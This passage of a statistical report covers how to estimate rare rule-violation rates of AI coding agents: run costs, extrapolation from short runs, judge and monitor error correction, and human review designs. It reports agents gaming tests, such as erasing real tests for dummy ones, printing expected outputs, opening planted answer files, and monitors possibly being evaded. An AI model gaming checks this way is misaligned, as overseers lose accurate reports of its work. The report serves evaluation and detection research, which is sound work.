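| $51 | Zhao and colleagues, Codex | 1.5% | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
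| $140 | Desai and colleagues, Opus 4.7 list prices | 4.1% | $420,000 | $4.2 million |

An evaluator should measure the cost of runs in a small pilot instead of relying on a published figure. Zhao and colleagues attribute Codex's high cost to its price per token, but that probably can't explain why it cost sixteen times as much as Claude Code, since Desai and colleagues list almost the same prices for later models from the two companies. Cost also depends on the scaffold. In SWE-Marathon, the median run of GPT-5.5 used 0.40 million tokens in Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, and 4.8 million in Codex, so the same budget would buy roughly twelve times as many runs of that model in Terminus 2.

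The pilot has to be large enough to include some expensive runs. In SWE-Marathon, the median run used 7.6 million tokens, but the average was 27.2 million, and the longest run used 877.4 million, about 32 times the average. A developer who budgeted 7.6 million tokens per run would use up the budget after about 28% of the planned runs.

Shortening an evaluation is easier than paying for more runs, because runs can be done in parallel. If each run takes five hours, 30,000 runs take 17 years one after another, but about six days with 1,000 running at a time. In practice, people and infrastructure cause delays. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, does six runs on each task in its suite, or about 1,000 in total. In theory these take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need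 fixing and reviewers check the runs flagged for possible reward hacking.

### Paying for tasks as well as runs

A long task can cost far more to build than to run once. Suppose building a task costs B, a run costs c, and the evaluator makes k runs on each of n tasks. The total cost is

C = n(B + kc)

With an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated violation rate is proportional to

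[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] / n

The ρ in the brackets comes from differences between tasks, which repeats cannot reduce. Substituting n = C/(B + kc) shows that, for a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

(B + kc) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

After multiplying this out, only two terms depend on k. One is kcρ, which grows with k, and the other is B(1 − ρ)/k, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of repeats is therefore

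k = √[(B/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a task costs $2,000 to build, a run costs $20, and ρ = 0.3, the formula gives k = √(100 × 0.7/0.3), or about 15. The next table shows what a budget of $100,000 buys with different numbers of repeats. The last two columns give the 95% upper bound if every run is clean, first under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.3 and then counting each task only once.

| Runs per task | Tasks | Runs | Effective runs at ρ = 0.3 | Bound at ρ = 0.3 | Bound at ρ = 1 |
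|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 47 | 235 | 107 | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| 15 | 43 | 645 | 124 | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 33 | 1,650 | 105 | 1.2% | 8.7% |

Running each task five or fifty times instead of fifteen reduces the number of effective runs by only about 15%. The assumed value of ρ matters much more. If ρ really is 0.3, going from one run per task to fifteen lowers the bound from 5.9% to 1.3%. If the agent always violates on a few tasks and never on the others, repeats add no information, and the bound rises slightly because they leave less money for new tasks.

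Developers usually test several models on the same tasks, which spreads the building cost and lowers the best number of runs per task for each model. Suppose a SWE-Marathon task cost $10,000 to build, which is plausible for a project with a human-written solution and hidden tests. If each run costs $140 and ρ = 0.3, an evaluator testing a single agent should make about 13 runs per task. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, running each combination five times per task. Spreading the building cost across the 13 combinations reduces it to about $770 each, and the best number of runs falls to between three and four. When the tasks already exist, the building cost is zero and the formula gives k = 0, which in practice means using a new task for every run until the tasks run out.

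### What short runs leave out

Cutting runs short is the most obvious way to save money. Suppose every step of a run carries the same 0.001% risk of a violation. By the formula for independent runs, a 1,000-step run has about a 1% chance of at least one violation, and a 200-step run has about a 0.2% chance. An evaluator who knew that the risk was constant could make 200-step runs and multiply their violation rate by five to estimate the rate for 1,000-step runs.

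Short runs would also cost less per step. If each step adds the same amount of text to the conversation and the model rereads the whole conversation at every step, the total input grows with the square of the number of steps. A 1,000-step run then uses 25 times as many tokens as a 200-step run. For the price of one long run, the evaluator could make 25 short ones, totalling 5,000 steps, and the bound on the full violation rate would be five times lower. Discounts for repeated input and scaffolds that summarise old text make the saving smaller.

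But the risk may well change during a run. If it rises in proportion to the number of steps taken so far, only 4% of the total risk falls in the first fifth of the run, since (1/5)² = 0.04. An agent with a 1% violation rate in full runs would show a rate of 0.04% in the short runs, and multiplying by five would give an estimate of 0.2%. The error can be worse if the rules change. Suppose an operator tells an agent at step 800 that it may no longer write to a shared database. The agent can't break that rule in a 200-step run, however many times the evaluator repeats the run.

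Extrapolating from short runs can also overestimate the violation rate. Suppose that in 1% of runs a setup error exposes an answer file, and in those runs the agent has a 2% chance of opening it at each step. About 98% of the exposed runs contain a violation within 200 steps, so the rate is 0.98% in 200-step runs and 1% in full runs. Multiplying the short-run rate by five because full runs are five times as long would give 4.9%.

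Each way of getting from short runs to long ones depends on a different assumption.

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Multiply the short-run rate by the ratio of lengths | Every step has the same small risk, in every run |
| Fit a curve to the rates at several lengths and extend it | The curve keeps its shape beyond the longest runs tested |
| Use the short-run rate unchanged | Runs that contain a violation have their first one early |
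| Replace long tasks with short ones | Short tasks offer the same opportunities, and the agent treats them the same way |

Without such an assumption, short runs do not tighten the bound on the full rate. If an evaluator makes 100 full runs and 3,000 short ones and finds no violations, the bound is 2.95%, the same as for the 100 full runs alone, because all the remaining risk could lie in steps the short runs don't reach. Restarting agents from saved late states can also save money, but it requires its own assumptions.

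Knowing about a limit can also change how an agent behaves. Desai and colleagues did not tell their agents how much time they had, and they note that an agent that knows whether it has two hours or ten may plan differently. A tight limit could also encourage cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) lowered the number of guesses allowed in Wordle, the hidden-word game, from six to two, and made two other puzzles harder in other ways. Agents cheated more often as the tasks got harder across most models and games, although each rate is rough because it comes from only ten runs. These results suggest that a short limit could raise the violation rate in the early steps while leaving later behavior unobserved.

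### When the first exploit appears

Roth and colleagues also measured when agents start to cheat. They gave agents access to a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, such as a file containing the answer, and their software automatically recorded every use of a shortcut. In the timing experiment, three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each made 20 runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, remembering the earlier games in the run. The first exploit often came only after several games, so an evaluation that stopped after one game would have missed many of the runs with an exploit.

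Once an agent had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive", but a higher rate after a first exploit doesn't prove that one exploit leads to the next. Something early in a run, such as the agent exploring the files, may make cheating likely throughout. A direct effect is still plausible, since an agent that has found the answer file knows where to look next time. In one published reasoning trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered reusing an approach that had worked in the previous game.

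Two other models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this setting. If they also had 20 runs each, the 95% upper bound on each model's cheating rate is 14%.

When an agent repeats its exploits, its violation rate depends on the length of the runs and on whether games or runs are counted, so a report should state both. Suppose an agent that hasn't yet cheated has a 5% chance of starting in each game, and cheats in every game after that. A one-game evaluation gives a violation rate of 5%. In ten-game runs, the same agent cheats at least once in 40% of runs and in 24% of all games. Roth and colleagues count a run as a violation if it contains any exploit, so their rates for single games, three-game runs and ten-game runs are not directly comparable.

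Wordle runs are short compared with software projects, where cheating can begin much later. Desai and colleagues describe three cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. After about 25 steps it concluded that this wasn't feasible, and then wrote a build script that erased the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. GPT-5.5, which was writing a C compiler, gave up on some features at about step 513 and made its program print the expected outputs of the visible tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did substantial honest work on an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers, before deciding at step 1,505 to detect when a test expected a program to be rejected, and to reject the program only then.

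An evaluation limited to 200 steps would have caught only the first of these cases. Desai and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common late exploits are.

### Attempts and exploits in 1,300 long runs

Desai and colleagues checked all 1,300 of their long runs to find out how often agents cheated. Each of the 13 combinations of model and scaffold made five runs on each of the 20 tasks, with time limits of two to ten hours. A language model read the record of every run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had attempted something that looked like an exploit, such as probing the grading software. A score of at least 0.85 meant the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the grader.

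| Result | Runs (of 1,300) | Share of runs | Tasks with at least one (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt or worse | 179 | 13.8% | 15 |
| Exploit in the submitted work | 132 | 10.2% | 10 |
| Exploit that earned a reward | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Each task had 65 runs. If every run had carried the same 10.2% chance of an exploit, practically all 20 tasks would have had at least one, but half of them had none. The exploits were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and they were also concentrated in certain models. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26.0% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, and together they account for 96 of the 132 exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one exploit in its 200 runs.

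MiniMax M2.7 submitted no exploits in 100 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 2.95% on its rate of submitting them. But the runs covered only 20 tasks, and counting each task once raises the bound to 14%. Across all 1,300 runs, none of the 132 submitted exploits earned a reward, and the same two calculations give upper bounds of 0.23% and 14% on the rate of rewarded exploits. These bounds apply only to hardened tasks, because the benchmark's maintainers had found and fixed 12 exploits before release. On tasks that had not been hardened, some of the 132 would probably have worked.

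Even these runs were often too short for the agent to finish. Desai and colleagues analysed 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks and found that the agent ran out of time in 165 of them (31%). Some of those agents might have used an exploit if given more time.

### Larger tasks and longer searches

Zhao and colleagues looked at the size of the task instead of the length of the run. In their 30 programming tasks, the agent sees tests that check one feature at a time. A second set of tests, which it never sees, checks whether the same features work together. The reward-hacking gap is the share of visible tests that the program passes minus the share of hidden tests that it passes:

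Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden)

The largest gaps grew with the size of the reference program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points among programs of fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of more than 25,000. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

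This trend is weaker evidence about violation rates than it may seem, because most of the gap between the two scores doesn't come from deliberate cheating. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. A typical agent wrote separate code for separate database commands, and the code failed when a query combined those commands. Larger programs are also harder to write, so the gap would probably grow with program size even for an honest agent with limited ability. An evaluator therefore can't convert a gap of 27 points into the share of runs that contain an exploit.

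One of the rare deliberate exploits shows how a longer search can raise the violation rate. Codex was writing a C compiler under AIDE, a search program that prompts an agent for many versions and continues from the best one. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

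A search that keeps the version with the best visible score can end with an exploit even if only one of its many versions contains one. If 1% of versions contain an exploit and an exploit always gets the best visible score, a search over 50 versions ends with an exploit about 39% of the time. The violation rate for a whole search can therefore be much higher than for a single version. Zhao and colleagues found that extra search steps did not eliminate the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

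### How a token limit biases the rate

Attempted exploits in SWE-Marathon used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, probably in part because copying an answer takes less work than producing it. Some of the difference may also come from which agents cheated, since Desai and colleagues don't say whether they compared runs with the same model and scaffold. GPT-5.5 used few tokens in the Terminus 2 scaffold, and 24 of the 42 failed runs they analyzed for that combination involved reward hacking.

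If runs with violations are shorter, a token limit mostly stops runs without violations. The effect on the measured violation rate depends on how the evaluator counts the runs that reach the limit. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs would include a violation if all were left to finish, a true rate of 1%, and a token limit stops 40% of the other 9,900. The table gives the measured rate in two cases. In the second, the limit also stops half of the violating runs before their violation.

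| Treatment of stopped runs | All violations come before the limit | Half come after it |
|---|---|---|
| Count as clean | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| Leave out | 1.66% | 0.83% |

Leaving out the stopped runs makes the rate too high in the first case, because most of the missing runs are honest. In the second case the two errors partly cancel, but an evaluator cannot tell that they do. Keeping every run in the denominator and reporting the rate of violations within the limit is clearer. The same problem arises when the money runs out while many runs are in progress, since the unfinished runs will mostly be long, honest ones.

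A single token limit can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. The median run of Claude Opus 4.7 in SWE-Marathon used 4.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. A limit of 10 million tokens would stop more than half of the runs in Claude Code and fewer than half in Terminus 2, so late violations would be more likely to go unseen in Claude Code. An evaluator can detect this by counting how often runs reach the limit in each scaffold. METR similarly checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

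### How few very long tasks exist

Even with unlimited money for runs, an evaluator may not have enough long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a human expert eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous version. Only five would take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The small number of tasks would severely limit estimates of violation rates. Suppose an agent makes six runs on each of the 228 tasks without a violation. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.22% if all 1,368 runs are independent and 1.3% if each task counts once. Counting each task once, the bound is 9.2% for the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and 45% for the five longest. More runs on those five tasks would not lower the 45% bound.

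METR has since added longer tasks and published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some are more open-ended. The count of five is therefore probably out of date. Getting the bound for tasks of 16 hours or longer below 5% would take 59 such tasks, counting each once.

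These lengths are estimates of human working time. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may take an agent only a few hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and thirty minutes of human time, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. If agents cheat more on harder tasks, as they did in the word games and puzzles, their violation rate could look flat on tasks of up to half an hour and then rise on longer ones, and an evaluator who ran only short tasks would not see the rise.

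## Errors in deciding which runs are violations

The estimates so far assume that every run has the correct label. Thousands of long transcripts are too many for people to read closely, so evaluators leave most of the labelling to a judge, usually another language model. When violations are rare, even a judge that is right 99% of the time can flag more clean runs than violations.

### Why most flags are false

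A judge's sensitivity is the share of violating runs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean runs that it flags. Suppose an agent's true violation rate is 0.2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean runs | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
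| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 1.18% of the runs, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged runs are violations.

Judges of real agent runs can do worse than this. METR (2025) released MALT, a set of 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for behaviours such as cheating, and used the manually reviewed ones to test monitors. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. At a violation rate of 0.2%, only about 3% of the runs flagged by such a monitor would be violations. The test may also overstate the monitors' sensitivity, because METR found the natural examples of cheating through odd scores, keyword searches and model-assisted classification, which tend to find the obvious cases.

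METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows the same problem at a higher rate. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) quotes its results: 18 of 789 runs contained reward hacking, and the judge had a false-positive rate of 4.6% and missed 16.7% of the violations. If those error rates describe the same 789 runs, the judge flagged about 50 runs, and 15 of those contained reward hacking.

The rate at which a monitor flags responses can therefore differ from the rate of violations. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, OpenAI ran a deception monitor in 2024 on its o1 model's responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses. With about 170 flags, the random error is small, and the 95% interval for the flagged rate is 0.15% to 0.20%. But the true rate of deception could be zero if the monitor wrongly flags 0.17% of honest responses. It could also be 0.85%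 if the monitor never flags an honest response and catches one deceptive response in five.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the violation rate. Write s for the sensitivity, r for the false-positive rate and F for the share of runs flagged. Flags come from violating runs and from clean runs, so

F = s · p + r · (1 − p)

Solving for the violation rate p gives

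p = (F − r) / (s − r)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. In the example above, the correction gives (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, which is the true rate.

The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to small errors in either one. The table shows the resulting estimate when the evaluator has the judge's error rates slightly wrong.

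| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 90% | 0.42% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 0.31% |
| 1.0% | 90% | 0.20% |
| 1.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| 1.2% | 90% | −0.02% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.23% |
| 1.0% | 70% | 0.26% |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of 20 points in sensitivity raises it by less than a third.

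Measuring the judge's false-positive rate precisely enough to correct the violation rate takes a very large number of labels. If the judge flags 10 of 1,000 runs that people have confirmed as clean, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected violation rate could then be anything from −0.7% to 0.8%. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to 0.02 points, a tenth of the true rate of 0.2%, would take about 310,000 confirmed clean runs. Labelling 50,000 runs by hand and counting the violations would give the same precision without the judge.

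*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests dividing the labels adaptively between clean and violating runs to shorten the confidence interval. In the example, the best division is about 165 clean runs for every violating run. Evaluators tend to do roughly the opposite, testing judges on collections of runs already caught cheating, which mostly measures sensitivity.

The correction has already failed on easier problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For films, it estimated the judge's specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares pairs of comments from peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. Its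 judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so any flagged rate below 3.2% becomes an estimate of 0%. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 0.7% to 9%, so an estimate of 0% may only reflect uncertainty about that rate. The paper includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals by redrawing the judge's error rates each time it resamples the data. This works with three false positives but would fail with none, as the cluster bootstrap does when there are no violations.

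No correction helps if the judge flags nothing, because with F = 0 the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes agents that handle transactions for real customers, and a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

Evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for each new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the judge's error rates are the same on every model. That assumption is very risky when violations are rare. If 0.2% of runs are violations and a new model's longer or stranger transcripts raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.2%, the corrected violation rate roughly doubles even though the model behaves no worse.

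### Checking the flagged runs and some of the others

A two-stage design avoids having to know the false-positive rate. The judge flags runs, and then people check every flagged run and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they find x violations among the flagged runs, and y among m runs drawn from the U unflagged ones, the estimated violation rate over all n runs is

(x + y · U/m) / n

In the example, people check 118 flagged runs and confirm 18 violations. Suppose they also check 300 of the 9,882 unflagged runs and find none. The estimated rate is 0.18%, close to the true 0.2%. But the 95% upper bound on the share of violations among the unflagged runs is 1.0%, so the judge could have missed as many as 98 violations, and the true rate in these 10,000 runs could be up to 1.16%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the runs that nobody checked, since the upper bound would be 0.27% if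 the evaluator knew that the judge had missed nothing.

The sample of unflagged runs also makes the estimate unstable, because each checked run stands for 33 others. The judge missed two violations, and there is a 6% chance that one of them is in the sample. If so, the estimate becomes 0.51%. A single labelling mistake by a reviewer has the same effect, so it makes sense for a second person to check any violation found among the unflagged runs. Reviewers should also not see the judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing.

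METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an investigation that used a much smaller sample. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on the hidden reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. Review of the highest-scoring cases confirmed that the classifier could recognise reasoning about cheating. The 10 random cases provide little evidence of what it missed, since even if all 10 were clean, the upper bound on the share of missed cases among the rest would be 26%.

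Comparing two detectors on the same runs is another way to estimate how many violations were missed. METR checked one set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs for suspiciously high scores and also used a model to monitor them. Both methods found the same two cheating runs, the monitor found two more, and the score check found one more. The monitor thus caught two of the three runs that the score check found. If the two methods' misses were unrelated, the estimated total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cheating runs, one more than the five they found together. If both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases, the total could be much higher, and METR warned that its counts might be significant underestimates.

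In a two-stage design, false alarms take up human reviewers' time but don't bias the estimate, so the judge should flag runs when in doubt. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, recommended this approach in 2025 after finding cheating in its own evaluations. It started with "overzealous" reviewer models, told, for instance, to flag every internet search, and narrowed the rules after people reviewed the results. It also combined several reviewer models, gave them the intended solution to each task, and rewrote vague task rules, which reduced false alarms.

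In the example, a looser judge with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5% would reduce the expected number of missed violations from 2 to 0.2, but people would have to check 519 flagged runs instead of 118. The evaluator would also need evidence that the sensitivity is 99%. Checking 300 unflagged runs and finding no violations would still leave an upper bound of about 1% on the share of violations among the unflagged runs.

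### Choosing which runs people check

Most judges give a score instead of a yes or no, like the suspicion scores for the SWE-Marathon runs. An evaluator can use the scores to divide the unflagged runs into groups, called strata, and check a larger share of the more suspicious ones. The evaluator then weights each stratum's result by the stratum's size.

Suppose a weaker judge misses 20 violations among the 9,882 runs it doesn't flag, and 18 of them are in the 1,000 runs it scored as most suspicious. Checking 300 unflagged runs at random gives an estimate of the number of missed violations with a standard error of about 25. Checking 150 of the 1,000 most suspicious runs and 150 of the others reduces the standard error to about 15.

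However, stratified sampling can raise the upper bound. If none of the 300 checks finds a violation, the upper bound is 98 missed violations with random sampling but 176 with stratified sampling, because all the missed violations could be among the low-scoring runs, which get only 150 of the checks. An evaluator who wants a guaranteed bound without trusting the scores should sample all the unflagged runs at the same rate.

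**Prediction-powered inference** uses the judge's labels on all runs to sharpen an estimate from a random sample of human labels. In the version called PPI++, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives it, the estimate is

v + λ · (F − f)

where v is the share of human-labelled runs with a violation, f is the share of those same runs that the judge flagged, and F is the share it flagged among the runs without human labels. If the human sample happens to contain more flagged runs than usual, it probably also contains more violations than usual, and the second term corrects for that. The weight λ controls the size of the correction, and the evaluator chooses it to minimise the variance. The method stays valid for large samples even if the judge is bad.

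It helps very little when violations are rare, because most flags are false. The next table compares ways of using 418 human labels in the example, the number the two-stage design required. The figures are rough because they come from large-sample formulas and the example has so few violations.

| Use of 418 human labels | Standard error of the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Random runs, Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.56 points |
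| Random runs, prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.50 points |
| Random runs, judge ignored | 0.22 points |
| Random runs, prediction-powered, best λ (0.15) | 0.20 points |
| All flagged runs and 300 unflagged ones | 0.09 points |

With λ = 1, the judge's false positives add so much noise that the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Even with the best λ and unlimited judge labels, the variance falls by only 14%. The judge is much more useful for choosing which runs people read.

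### Limiting the judge's error rates

Evaluators often know something about a judge beyond what the available labels show, for instance that it rarely flags clean runs. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (ICLR 2026) uses such knowledge in its estimate, combining a small set of human labels, a large set of judge labels, and known limits on the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

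The method calculates the probability of all the labels under each combination of p, s and r. For example, a human-labelled violation that the judge flagged has probability p · s, and a human-labelled clean run that the judge flagged has probability (1 − p) · r. A flagged run without a human label could be either, so its probability is the sum of the two. The method finds the combination that makes the observed labels most probable, keeping s and r within their permitted ranges, and uses its value of p as the estimate. This assumes that the human labels are correct, runs are independent, and the judge has the same error rates in both sets.

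A later version of the paper, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), computes the permitted ranges from the human labels themselves. These ranges contain no outside knowledge. They mostly steady the estimate when labels are scarce, but they introduce a small bias, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover using the labels twice.

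The method was tested on toxic-comment classification and on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and uses separate error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. These gains are equivalent to roughly 10% and 43% more human labels. All the tests used short texts, so they don't show how well the method would work on agent runs.

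For the example's 500 human labels and 9,500 judge labels, their formulas give a standard error of 0.20 points from the human labels alone. Adding the judge labels would reduce it to 0.11 points if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly. But assuming a false-positive rate of 0.9% when the true rate is 1% would bias the estimate upwards by about 0.08 points. Fixing the false-positive rate improves the estimate only if the assumed rate is within about 0.2 points of the true one, and confirming that would take about 9,500 runs known to be clean. Such runs could come from an environment where the exploits are impossible, but the judge might make different mistakes there.

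*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that tests whether the violation rate is below a limit, without estimating the rate. The method first converts that limit into a limit on the flagged rate. In the example, a 1% limit on violations becomes a 1.89% limit on flagged runs. The method then lowers the converted limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. The paper's main simulation used a failure limit of 25% with 100 human labels. If an agent's violation rate were 0.2%, 100 human labels would contain no violation 82% of the time, and in those cases the evaluator could not estimate the judge's sensitivity.

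### EvilGenie's detectors and ambiguous tasks

EvilGenie shows how much a measured rate depends on the detector and on the definition of an exploit. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with the test script and most of the test cases, so that agents could store the expected answers or edit the tests. They used three detectors:

- **Hidden tests.** The agent never sees up to ten of the test cases. Passing all the visible tests but failing a hidden one counts as suspicious.
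- **File checks.** Any change to the test files raises a flag.
- **Language-model judges.** These read the problem and the final solution, but not the transcript.

People then reviewed the flagged solutions and spot-checked some of the others. They counted the rest as clean, so the published rates are lower bounds.

The detectors often disagreed. Judging by the published percentages, the reviewers confirmed 14 exploits across Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The hidden tests caught seven. Of the other seven, four passed every test and three failed even the visible ones. The hidden tests also flagged four honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and three solutions that used shortcuts Gabor and colleagues classify separately as heuristics. The file check caught one exploit, by Gemini. The final solution was correct, so the other two detectors would have missed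 it. The file check also flagged several runs in which Gemini had only deleted the test script after finishing.

The best judges did better. On 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 wrongly flagged three and missed two exploits. (Gabor and colleagues count 12 exploits in this set, but the published counts for every judge imply 11.) Both missed exploits were on ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers or contain errors. GPT-5 caught every exploit on the other problems, but there were only four, and a judge with a sensitivity of 50% would catch all four 6% of the time. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with judges on larger code bases.

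The ambiguous problems have a large effect on the exploit rate.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 9 ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| All 154 problems | 3.2% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Unambiguous, counting heuristics as exploits | 1.4% | 22.8% | 0.7% |

Nine problems, 6% of the total, account for nine of the 14 exploits. On some of them an agent can hardly pass without cheating, and it is debatable whether some actions, such as correcting a faulty test, are cheating. Without these nine problems, Codex's rate falls from 3.2% to 0.7%. For Claude Code, the definition of an exploit matters more than the choice of problems, because counting heuristics as exploits multiplies its rate on unambiguous problems by eleven. An evaluator who chooses the definition only after seeing the results can therefore report almost any rate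 between 2% and 23%.

### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

Labels can also change conclusions about what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans if the model completes tasks of that length 50% of the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using a strategy the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

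METR's post gives these examples but doesn't explain in detail how METR found the cheating runs. In 2025, METR generally filtered runs by score or with a monitor, then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. Even careful reviewers had to make debatable decisions. For example, in one coding task, o3 often tried to read answers that weren't available, and METR chose to count these attempts as cheating.

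The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those runs as failures is stricter, but the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

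METR would be more worried about severe misalignment if later models showed far fewer such behaviours, because the models might have learned to evade detection. If a new model cheats as often as the old one but the monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, the number of confirmed violations halves. Checking every flagged run would not reveal this drop in sensitivity. In the example of 10,000 runs, the judge would now miss 11 violations instead of 2, and a random sample of 300 unflagged runs would have about a 71% chance of containing none of them.

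## Estimating the rate from a model that violates more often

An evaluator can collect violations faster by running an altered version of the model that breaks rules more often, then using the results to estimate the original model's rate. Importance sampling weights each run to correct for the alteration, while extrapolation extends a trend from altered models to the original. Researchers have used these methods to estimate rates as low as one in a billion, but only on short text outputs. None of the four methods described below has a published test on long runs in which an agent uses tools.

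### Weighting the runs of another model

Write p(y) for the probability that the original model produces a particular run y, and q(y) for the probability that the altered model, called the proposal model, produces the same run. With V(y) = 1 for a run with a violation and 0 otherwise, the violation rate of the original model is

rate = Σ p(y) · V(y)

summed over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) changes nothing:

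rate = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · V(y)

This second sum is an average over runs of the proposal model. The evaluator can therefore draw N runs from the proposal model, give each the weight w = p(y)/q(y), add up the weights of the runs with a violation, and divide by N:

estimate = (1/N) Σ w(y) · V(y)

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every violating run that the original can.

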